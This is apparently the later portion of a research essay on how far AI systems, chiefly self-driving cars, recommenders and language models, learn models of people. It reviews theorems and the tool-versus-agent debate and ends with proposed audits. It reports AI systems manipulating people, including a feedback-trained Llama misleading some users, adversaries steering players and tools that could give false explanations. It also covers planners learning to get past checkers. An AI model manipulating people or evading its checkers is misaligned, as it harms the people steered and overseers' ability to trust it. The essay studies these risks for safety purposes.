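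| Pluribus | No model of individuals | Self-play | One hand | No | Bets | Incentive, covertness |
| Two-squares adversary | 3 | Records of 484 players | 100 choices | Their choices | Content | Incentive, covertness, small harm |
| Long-run recommender | 3 | Simulated users | Many visits | Their engagement | Content | Incentive, harm, probably covertness |
| Cicero | 2, 3 and part of 4 | Records of human games, planning | One turn | No | Speech | Incentive, intent, covertness by omission |
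| Llama trained on feedback | 2 and 3 | General text, simulated users | One conversation | Their approval | Speech | Incentive, covertness, harm |

The clearest cases of manipulation, near the bottom of the table, do not have the highest modelling levels. They mostly have a reward that measures people's choices or approval, and they act through content or speech, which people find harder to check than a car's movement. But the reward and the channel tend to change together from row to row, so the table cannot show which of them matters. Theory and experiments that change one factor at a time are more useful for separating their effects.

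### Theorems about what a competent agent must know

One explanation for why agents' models of people grow is that greater competence requires it. A car that handles more situations would have to learn more about the people in them, whatever its designers wanted. Cuzzolin's argument that rare situations call for theory of mind is an informal version of this claim, and several theorems support a similar one for agents in general.

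The oldest comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They considered a regulator whose action $R$ combines with the state of a system $S$ to produce an outcome $Z$. A regulator succeeds if the outcome is as predictable as possible, which means that it has the lowest possible entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Suppose a thermostat facing the same weather sometimes brings the room to 20 degrees and sometimes to 21. It could lower the entropy by always choosing whichever temperature is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces one outcome for each state of the system, and any remaining variation in its actions is unnecessary. Conant and Ashby concluded that the simplest of the best regulators follows a fixed rule, $R = h(S)$, and called such a regulator a model of the system.

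This is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that only copied its input would qualify, and that the proof assumes the regulator already has perfect knowledge of the system. The definition of success is also odd. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) discusses the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which would count as good. Under such a weak definition of "model", even a car that uses a fixed rule to set its speed from the gap ahead could be a model of traffic, though it represents nothing about drivers.

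Wentworth also worked out when a regulator would need an internal model. It must make the best possible decisions, store early information for later use, store as little as possible, and face enough different decisions later. For example, a car might estimate how likely a driver is to be attentive before it knows what it will have to do. If its only later decision is whether to merge, and merging is the better choice when that probability is above 90%, the car needs to remember only whether its estimate was above 90%. If it might also have to decide how closely to follow, with a cutoff of 60%, it also needs to remember whether the estimate was above 60%. With enough different decisions, it has to remember the probability itself. The richer model is needed because the tasks vary, and a narrow agent's tasks vary less.

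*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. But these beliefs belong partly to the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial. This version of the theorem covers nearly every case in the table, so it reveals little about how much any of them knows.

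### Robust agents and general agents

Two more recent theorems have stronger conclusions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent's performance stays close to the best possible under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be recovered from its choices. When performance falls only slightly short of the best possible, the error in the model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

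A driving system of this kind would still drive well if someone told it that drivers in the next city use their phones twice as much. To do so, it would need to have learned how phone use affects braking, even though it can't detect the phones. This is good support for the competence explanation, because the system would have learned hidden facts about people as well as how they move.

The conditions are demanding, however. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant part of its environment, and the original proof assumes that its decisions do not affect that environment. Any car that merges violates this assumption. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes it and applies the method to settings with several agents. But the required model still covers only things that affect the agent's reward. A driver's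 attention affects whether there is a collision, but their debts or loneliness mostly do not, so even a perfectly robust driving agent would have little need to represent the latter.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one environment. Their agent accepts a goal made up of successive sub-goals, and $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals it can handle. Its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, an outsider can recover an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

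$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In this method, the outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals that cannot both come true. In the merge, one goal might be that the van yields in at most five of ten attempts, and the other that it yields in more than five. An agent that is good at achieving goals will pick the likelier one. By changing the number and watching where the agent switches, the outsider can work out how often the agent's choices imply the van will yield.

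Suppose the van yields 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1. For an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. For one that can handle only three, the limit is 52 points, so the recovered probability could be anywhere from 8% to 100%.

### Agents whose tasks last seconds

Task length in the theorem is measured in sub-goals rather than seconds, but a short task usually has few sub-goals. A merge might consist of edging over, waiting for the gap and moving in. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only goals that its next action must achieve, nobody can recover useful limits on the probabilities from its choices, even if it is perfect at those goals. To open a gap with its next move, a car needs to know which move is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

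So these theorems do not imply that a car that plans a few seconds ahead must have a detailed model of people. They do not rule one out either, since MotionLM learned from hundreds of hours of human driving to forecast only eight seconds ahead. In an experiment in a small artificial world, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model of that world even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Real agents may therefore know more than the theorems guarantee.

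Traffic also breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. The proof requires that the agent observe its environment fully, that the environment's rules never change, and that every state be reachable from every other. A car cannot observe drivers' thoughts, drivers change how they treat a car after a dozen encounters, and a crashed car may not drive again.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything, which brings it closer to traffic. But if an agent's goals concern only what it observes, it need not know the hidden world behind the observations. A car rewarded for progress and for avoiding collisions has goals close to this kind. The proof also relies on an agent that can wander at random until it succeeds. Nearly every driving planner penalizes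 delay, and Cifuentes notes that such a penalty might make the result false.

A planner with one fixed reward is also not a general agent in this sense, because nobody can give it arbitrary goals. The language models behind systems like Alpamayo come much closer to being one. The theorems therefore give more reason to expect rich models of people in the general systems developers start from than to expect such models to come from the driving task itself.

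### Objective, horizon and channel

The other explanation is that a system's model of people, and how it uses that model, depend on what it is rewarded for, how far ahead it is rewarded, and how it can act on people. On this view, a system with a crude model of someone can still steer them if it is rewarded for doing so, while a system with a detailed model may not use it.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested part of this in the Overcooked kitchen. They trained agents with memory to make soup with simulated partners, some faster at preparing ingredients and others at serving. The agents' only reward was for soup. One version of the agent could decide which job its partner did, and another could not. The researchers then used simple statistical models called linear probes to try to read each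 partner's speeds from the agent's memory.

The probes did much better on agents that had met varied partners and could assign the jobs. Agents that had met the same partners but could not influence them retained less about the partners' speeds. This is fairly good evidence that being able to influence a partner leads an agent to develop a model of that partner, even without a reward for modelling. It also partly supports the competence explanation, because control over the jobs made the partner's speed useful to know.

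Other cases isolate the effects of the objective and the horizon. The Berkeley car affected drivers differently when researchers changed only its reward, and both the recommender and the air-hockey robot influenced the other party more when later encounters counted toward their objectives. None of these studies changed only the channel, so the evidence that it matters is weaker.

A persuasion experiment separates influence from knowledge of the individual even more clearly. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 try to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target did not know four of the nine facts about the proposals. Revealing two particular facts would win the target over, but revealing all four would make a different proposal look best. The persuader therefore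 had to work out what the target knew and wanted, then choose what to disclose.

When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if it could see the target's knowledge and values. If it had to find them out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. But when the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see the targets' knowledge or views. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded through rhetoric, without needing to plan around a particular person's mind.

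This shows that a persuader can change a person's mind while lacking an important skill for understanding that person. It doesn't make o3 a crude model of people, since o3 had learned from a vast amount of human writing. Newer models may well have the skill.

### What each explanation leaves out

The competence explanation fits the agents that learned to merge late in GIGAFLOW's training, and Waymo's finding that forecasting and simulated driving improved together. It also fits the planner that kept its influence over drivers by predicting what they would learn. The failures at police traffic breaks also fit this explanation, because a gap in understanding limited how well the cars could drive.

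But competence does not always require a richer model. PDM-Closed nearly solved its original test at level 0. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes a similar result from a US military research programme that built AI coaches with theory-of-mind abilities for search and rescue teams. The teams could do well without much social interaction, so those abilities added little. The paper also cites simulations in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable negotiations but could do harm in simpler ones.

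Objective, horizon and channel explain the two-squares adversary and the recommender much better, since both had rewards that depended on what people chose or watched. They also explain why ReD doesn't influence other drivers, because it has no reward to pursue on the road and no means of acting there. Pluribus fits only partly, because it learned to bluff without a reward that measured anyone's state of mind.

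Neither explanation fits the black-box driving learner in the Berkeley experiments well. Under either one, it should have learned that people make room, but its data contained no examples of this. Richens and Everitt likewise say of their own theorem that a task may require a causal model that an agent cannot learn from its training data.

Alpamayo has the opposite history. It inherited knowledge of people before driving required that knowledge or a driving reward could favour using it. This inheritance is a separate route to a rich model of people, and probably the fastest.

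I think a system needs only the facts about people that change its best action to do its task competently. Whether it uses those facts to steer anyone depends mostly on its objective, horizon and channel. What it has learned about people also depends on its data and the model it started from, so it can have learned much less or much more than its task requires.

### Whether a driving model could transfer

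Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for any other objective in the same environment, without more data. This kind of transfer is plausible for driving, since the Berkeley planner used one model of drivers for several purposes.

A model learned only from traffic is much less likely to transfer to shopping or politics, because the variables are different and a forecast of braking contains no information about what a person would buy. Even within the two-squares game, the adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm lost most of its advantage when it played against the model of human players. A more abstract strategy might transfer, such as testing a person and then exploiting the response, but none of the studies above examined this.

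An experiment could test for transfer by training two copies of the same network to drive for the same length of time. In one copy's simulator, the other drivers would react to the car, and the reward would favour getting them to give way. In the other copy's simulator, the other drivers would replay recorded movements, so the car could not influence them. Researchers would then keep each network's memory fixed, replace its inputs and outputs, and give both networks the same small amount of practice at the two-squares game before testing them on real players. If the network that had influenced drivers steered players better, or learned to steer them with less practice, that would be evidence of transfer.

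The whole experiment would need repeating with a pretrained language model, using Moore and colleagues' persuasion task as well as the game. The original model would have to take the same tests before any driving training, because a driving system that persuades people well may only have kept what it knew before. Linear probes like those of Mon-Williams and colleagues could then show whether the features that tracked yielding drivers also track persuadable people. If the copy trained with reactive drivers outperformed both the replay-trained copy and the original model, that would show that learning to influence people on the road had made the system better at influencing them elsewhere.

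## What the cases mean for the claim that narrow tools are safe

People variously argue that tool AI is safe because it knows little about people, because it does not act on its own, because it can do only one kind of task, or because a person checks its work. Self-driving cars act without asking anyone and need some knowledge of people to do so, which makes it harder to defend the view that a tool is safe because it knows little about people or does only one kind of task. They provide only indirect evidence about tools that wait for a person's approval.

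### Tools that calculate but do not act

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which he thought had simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent with a goal. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. His example is Google Maps, which scores routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The software has no goal that the user's agreement would serve, so nothing would lead it to "trick" anyone.

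Karnofsky describes both tools and agents as calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the main alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can choose to build the tool.

Karnofsky's argument for tool AI does not require the tool to be narrow or ignorant. He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and such a tool could know a great deal about people. He expected it to be safe because it would not act and because someone would read its summary before anyone acted on it.

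In the merge example, the Berkeley planner scores waiting at −4 and moving over at −1, because it predicts that the van's driver will brake. A tool version would display these scores and the predicted braking, and leave the choice to the person in the car. If that person chose to move over, the van's driver would still lose the same 4 points. The display would help the person in the car judge the plan, but the van's driver, whose behaviour the plan changes, would never see the display.

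Separating the steps would affect probing more. Karnofsky's tool works with the data it is given and, if more would help, explains what to collect and why. The probing car collects its data by nudging towards people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that someone still has to turn into mathematics. A very capable system cannot show its whole calculation. When the chess program Deep Blue recommended a move, its full reason was a search through billions of sequences of moves. The tool therefore has to select what to tell the user, which requires some measure of a good explanation. One natural measure is how closely the user's beliefs about the plan match reality, but applying it requires a model of the user. If designers score explanations by their results instead, the tool may score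 better by telling the user something false that leads them to the outcome it rates highest.

The problem Yudkowsky describes arises only if the tool chooses its explanations, and he does not claim that any particular failure is certain. Google Maps shows a route line and a travel time in a fixed layout, which doesn't require a model of the reader. A voice assistant built on a language model chooses its words, so his objection applies to it much more strongly.

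### Advice and the people it affects

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a system can have broad knowledge and still be safe. He expects advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services with bounded tasks, and his main example is translation. A perfect translator would need to know about human motives, sport, history and much else, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. He expects broad knowledge to be similarly valuable, and harmless in itself, in tasks from driving cars to engineering urban transport. He thinks the same knowledge could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without constraint.

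This version relies on bounded tasks and human oversight. The cases support separating what a system knows from what it does with that knowledge, since ReD's detailed model of a driver is used only to judge crashes. But a bounded task is not enough to make a tool safe, because the two-squares adversary's very small task was to steer people. Drexler also suggests that for self-driving cars, it may be fairly straightforward to set standards for what people approve of, which looks too optimistic. Sun and colleagues' three standards of courtesy gave different answers about who should go first at a junction, and Waymo found that cars could be too passive as well as too pushy.

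Drexler's most useful idea for this debate concerns how to score advice. Suppose a navigation service recommends a route that saves 10 minutes. If it describes the route plainly, 60% of users take it. If it exaggerates the traffic on the other road, 90% do. Let $m$ be the message, $a$ the recommended action and $V(a)$ the benefit if the user takes it. A service scored on results maximises

$$P(\text{accept} \mid m)\; V(a)$$

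and gets 6 minutes for the plain message and 9 for the exaggerated one. A service scored on what happens *if* the user accepts maximises only $V(a)$, which is 10 minutes either way, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user. It gains nothing by telling the truth either, and designers would still have to reward accuracy separately.

This remedy protects the client but not third parties. A merging adviser scored this way would still recommend moving over, because once the passenger accepts the move, its value depends on the van's driver braking. The objective has to include the van's driver to protect them, as Sun and colleagues' courtesy term does.

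The remedy also depends on companies choosing to use it. Drexler warns that in a competitive market the most popular systems may be those that give the most seductive advice. Llama's training on thumbs-up feedback is a small example of what happens when approval becomes part of the reward. Even if every version of a system had a clean objective, a company that kept the version users liked best would still be selecting for acceptance.

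### The pressure to let tools act

Gwern, a writer on AI and statistics, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will tend to lose out to agents even if the tools are safer, partly for economic reasons. People ask for directions because they want to get somewhere, and they would prefer a car that took them there. As the machine gets faster, human approval of its decisions also accounts for more of the delay. If approval takes a share $h$ of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast.

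For example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 took about 0.1 seconds per decision. If a passenger needed 1.5 seconds to approve each one, approval would take up 94% of the total time, and even an instant planner would make the process only 7% faster. Removing approval would make it 16 times as fast. In the merge, the gap might have closed before the passenger had read the display.

Drexler accepts this for driving, where fast reactions are valuable, but not for long-term strategy, where people have time to choose among options that a machine suggests. On that view, people would still set a car's destination and the rules it follows. Much of the oversight of robotaxis already works this way, with people deciding on objectives before the cars drive and issuing recalls afterwards. Such oversight can correct a pattern of behaviour, but it can't stop a particular car from edging towards a patrol car.

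Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose what data to collect. The driving experiments support this fairly well. In Wang, Lyu and Dolan's simulation, a car that varied its own speed estimated another driver's preferred speed much better than one that only watched. But an agent learns more only if it tries the right things. Swamy and colleagues' black-box learner learned nothing from its own attempts until the researchers added examples of successful merges.

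Gwern also notes that tools influence the world without acting on it. When a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the same side street, it changes the traffic it was measuring. Each driver may have chosen the route freely and still be worse off than if the app had never suggested it. A person's approval also means less, because people who rely on a tool check it less and lose the skill to catch its mistakes.

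A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described this progression as ordinary practice. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once its answers are reliable, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator learned to do this safely through long experience and many errors, and was still sometimes surprised by the results.

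*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* later treated the dispute as a forecast that events could test. In driving, both sides have been partly right. Millions of people still use navigation apps that only give directions, while Waymo sells rides in cars that drive themselves. Gwern allows that law and the fear of rare disasters can slow the shift from tools to agents, as when California decided in November 2026 to take driverless Waymos off its freeways. Karnofsky foresaw that some people would build agents to get ahead of rivals, and thought security measures should stop them. Either way, a system remains a tool only as long as someone keeps it from acting on its own.

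### The case for leaving people out

Some AI safety researchers do rely on a system's ignorance of people for safety. They want more work on advanced systems that contain no models of humans. One proposal would confine a powerful system to science and engineering, where it might learn mathematics and physics from problems whose answers a computer can check. They hope that a system that has never learned about people cannot plan around them.

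Their main argument is about audits. Suppose a system designs a transport network, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows only about transport, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If it also knows what inspectors tend to approve, the design may look good because it suits their habits. Say 20% of the system's possible designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 69% chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of the inspectors leads them to approve 60% of the bad designs, that chance falls to 27%. The study by Wen and others is direct evidence for this concern, because it found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

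A similar problem occurs in driving research even when no person judges the system. PDM-Closed modeled almost nothing about people, but its scoring rules closely resembled those of the nuPlan benchmark used to test it. An audit of a driving system therefore needs to be independent of whatever the designers used to build it, whether that was a benchmark or a person's approval.

The researchers also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, a system meant to satisfy people may pursue what they most dislike, whereas a system meant to solve puzzles would just fail at them. Something like this happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where a coding error reversed a language model's reward and the model learned to write fluent text of the kind people rated worst. Other parties might also threaten to harm people in order to influence a system that cares about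 human welfare. Two more speculative concerns are that a very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and that a system trained to predict people with goals might develop parts with goals of their own.

The same researchers concede that human models are hard to avoid, because people want AI for human purposes and a useful task is difficult to specify without some model of what they mean. Even a transport problem or a puzzle contains clues about the people who set it. Critics add that a system has to learn a lot about what people want before it can be very useful, so removing that information limits what it can do. A system that knew nothing about people would also be little help in making other AI systems safe for them, so it could leave the world with powerful new technology and no better way to control it.

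The concession settles the question for cars. Trautman's robot runs in a cafeteria suggest that removing a car's model of human behavior would mostly hurt the people around it.

### How close prediction is to manipulation

The strongest claim in the case against human models is that a system that models people accurately is very close, among possible designs, to one that manipulates them. One critic replied with the example of a data scientist at a police department. Detectives are wasting time on crimes they will never solve, so the data scientist trains a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns facts about a crime into a probability that the police will solve it:

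$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of facts and $w$ is the list of their weights. The critic asks whether anyone would oppose this project for being too close to a machine for committing the perfect crime.

Few people would. To build such a machine, someone would have to combine the prediction with a search through possible crimes for the one with the lowest $p$, a reward for finding it and a way to carry it out. The formula does nothing by itself, though it could help a criminal.

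The driving cases show roughly how much has to change before a system can manipulate people. The Berkeley planner already had a search, a reward and a car to control, so the researchers only had to add one term to the reward to make it slow people down. A forecaster like MotionLM needs more, because someone has to try out different moves for the car, score the reactions it predicts and connect the result to the steering. Dezfouli and colleagues did something similar when they trained an adversary against a model that had previously only predicted players' behavior. Manipulation therefore takes only a small change when a planner already uses a model that predicts responses to the machine's own actions. It takes a much larger change with a level 0 forecast, which stays the same whatever the machine does.

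A leading advocate of avoiding human models at first worried mainly that a system might drift from modelling people into manipulating them. The advocate's main concern later became that overseers might be unable to tell the two apart by looking inside the system. Overseers might learn to recognise whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but they would find it far harder to tell whether a system thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them.

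A critic agreed that the distinction was hard to draw but was more optimistic about oversight. The critic thought that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, so a physics system would learn little and a marketing system a great deal. The critic accepted that the method of oversight matters too. If people judge only a system's results, it may learn little about them, but if they also judge its reasoning, it learns something about how they think. Without feedback on its reasoning, a system has to develop its own ways of reasoning, which may be harder to understand. The critic also expected that keeping systems ignorant of people would stop working as they became much more capable, because a system with goals in the outside world would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

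Driving gives some support to the claim that narrow tools are safe. In the Berkeley planner, anyone can find the term that counts the benefit of changing another driver's behaviour, but a network that runs from cameras to steering could represent that benefit across millions of weights. Mon-Williams and colleagues could read a partner's speed from an agent's memory, but they would have needed other tests to find out what the agent did with that information.

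But a rule that banned models of people would also miss some cases. The ring-road car changed the behaviour of about 20 drivers without predicting any of them, and Pluribus learned to bluff without any data about people. The trustee that exploited investors did use a model of people, but one with a memory of three numbers, which an inspector looking for a rich understanding of people could easily overlook.

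### Limits on combinations and on goals

One current proposal would stop the development of AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, but allow those that lack at least one of the three. It would allow a very capable robotaxi to drive without supervision because its job is narrow. The proposal is mainly meant to prevent people from losing control of AI, and driving gives no reason to doubt that narrowness helps with that. But it would do little about manipulation on a smaller scale, because the two-squares adversary was neither general nor intelligent by any ordinary standard.

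A rule of this kind also has to specify whether to measure the generality of the product's job or of the network behind it. A car that runs a small version of Alpamayo has steering output as narrow as any other car's, but its network may keep some of what it learned from general text. A regulator who looked only at the car's job would call the system narrow, but might not after testing the network.

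Other researchers propose building a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. It would answer questions with honest probabilities and could check an agent's plans, blocking any that were too likely to cause harm. Such a system might know a great deal about people, and its safety would come from its lack of goals. ReD is a modest precedent because it judges driving without driving.

A predictor like this can still become the hard part of someone else's system for manipulating people, as Dezfouli and colleagues' model of players did. If a company trained a planner to get past a checker, the planner might learn what the checker misses. A component's lack of goals protects people only if developers also control what they train against it.

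### Which versions survive

| Version | What its safety relies on | Result for driving | If developers build it from a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show plans, do not act (Karnofsky) | No autonomy, human approval | Too slow for merging, and protects only the person who approves | Survives for fixed displays, weaker when the tool chooses its words |
| Bounded services (Drexler) | Bounded tasks, human oversight | Survives if the objective covers other road users | Survives, but the bounds need testing |
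| No human models | Ignorance of people | Fails, because merging needs them | Fails |
| No combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Missing at least one of the three | Allows robotaxis, but does not address small-scale manipulation | Depends on whether the rule covers the job or the network |
| Predictor without goals | No goals, no action | Works for judging cars, not for driving them | Survives if nobody trains an agent against it |

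The argument that narrow tools are safe because they know little about people fails most clearly when a driving system is built from a language model, which has already learned about people before it is trained to drive. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that pruning can remove some of this knowledge, but they did not test whether pruning removes the ability to persuade.

Ignorance of people might still keep a science system safe, but only if the system learned solely from problems with checkable answers and its reward did not depend on anyone's approval. If scientists rated its explanations, it would learn something about them from the ratings, and even a little knowledge of people can be enough to make a system unsafe.

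The cases best support a more modest claim. A narrow system that knows about people is unlikely to manipulate them if its reward gives it little to gain from doing so, it gets no credit for later encounters, it keeps no records of individuals, and it can affect people only in ways they can see and check. Even under these conditions, a car could still push another driver as hard as its objective allows within a single merge.

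### Limits that could replace ignorance

Limits on the **objective** would exclude rewards for a person's speed, choices, attention or approval. That would rule out the car in the Berkeley user study, the feed and the feedback-trained Llama. But a car rewarded for its own progress would still benefit when another driver brakes. Designers could prevent this by having the car plan as if nobody reacted to it, but then it would wait on the ramp instead of merging. A courtesy term in the objective is a better compromise.

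Limiting a system's horizon would mean counting its reward only until the end of each encounter. This was enough to keep Xie and colleagues' air-hockey robot from steering its opponent's shots. The limit is imperfect, because Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender still shifted users' tastes, though less than one with a longer horizon. It would also make a car somewhat less able to preserve other drivers' goodwill, since the planner that predicted what people would learn sometimes had a reason to hold back.

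Limits on **memory** need to cover both the car and the company's recordings. A car can discard its estimate of a driver after they part, as the probing systems do, but the fleet's recordings still go back to the company, which uses them to train the next version. If drivers in one city give way to a firm nudge, the next version may learn to nudge more firmly there, even though no car remembers anyone.

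Limits on the **channel** are probably the easiest to enforce. A planner that can only steer, brake and signal affects people through movements they can watch. A voice assistant could use fixed phrases for anything about safety, such as why the car braked or when the passenger must take over, and talk freely about other topics, such as restaurants. Keeping the assistant's estimates of the passenger from the planner would also prevent the arrangement in Intent2Drive, where one person's hurry affects other drivers. The drawback is that a passenger who felt sick would have to ask for a gentler ride.

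These limits work best together. A system with a short horizon can still exploit someone within one conversation, and a car that cannot talk can still learn to swerve at nervous drivers if it is rewarded for startling them.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor with access to the training setup could start by checking, for each term in the reward, whether the system could raise it by changing what a person does or believes, and whether that person would object. Some terms that look harmless fail this test. For example, "trips completed without a complaint" rewards a voice assistant for talking people out of complaining.

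The auditor could test how much a planner relies on influencing people by replacing its forecast of their reactions with recorded movements that do not respond to the car, then checking which decisions change. In the merge example, the planner would wait instead of moving over. If the system has no separate forecast, the company could train a second copy in a simulator where other drivers replay recorded movements. Moves that appear only in the copy trained with reactive drivers probably depend on changing what people do. Such moves are not wrong in themselves, but the auditor would know to examine them.

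Targeting needs a different test, because it can be hidden in average results. Standard tests found nothing unusual in the Llama model that had learned to mislead 2% of its users. For a car, the auditor could simulate drivers who differ only in how readily they brake, and count how often the car cuts in front of each kind. If the car cut in front of ordinary drivers in 10% of encounters and timid ones in 15%, about 700 encounters with each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. A simulator could run these very quickly, but the result would be reliable only to the extent that its timid drivers behaved like real ones.

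Memory is easier to test. The auditor could send the same simulated driver past the car twice, once with the same number plate and once with a new one, and check whether the car behaves differently. The auditor could also examine the company's data-retention rules and how it chooses training clips, to see whether the fleet retains information that an individual car discards.

For a system that gives advice, the auditor could keep the recommended action fixed and vary how reluctant the user seems. A tool that follows Drexler's rule might explain more to a confused user, but it should not make the alternatives sound worse to a reluctant one. If developers started from a general model, the auditor should also compare the model's ability to persuade before and after the driving training.

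Outsiders can measure how often other drivers brake hard near a robotaxi, but they cannot see its reward function or replace its forecasts. A regulator would have to require that access, and require it again after each software update. When Waymo made its cars more assertive, pedestrians and other drivers had to find out for themselves.
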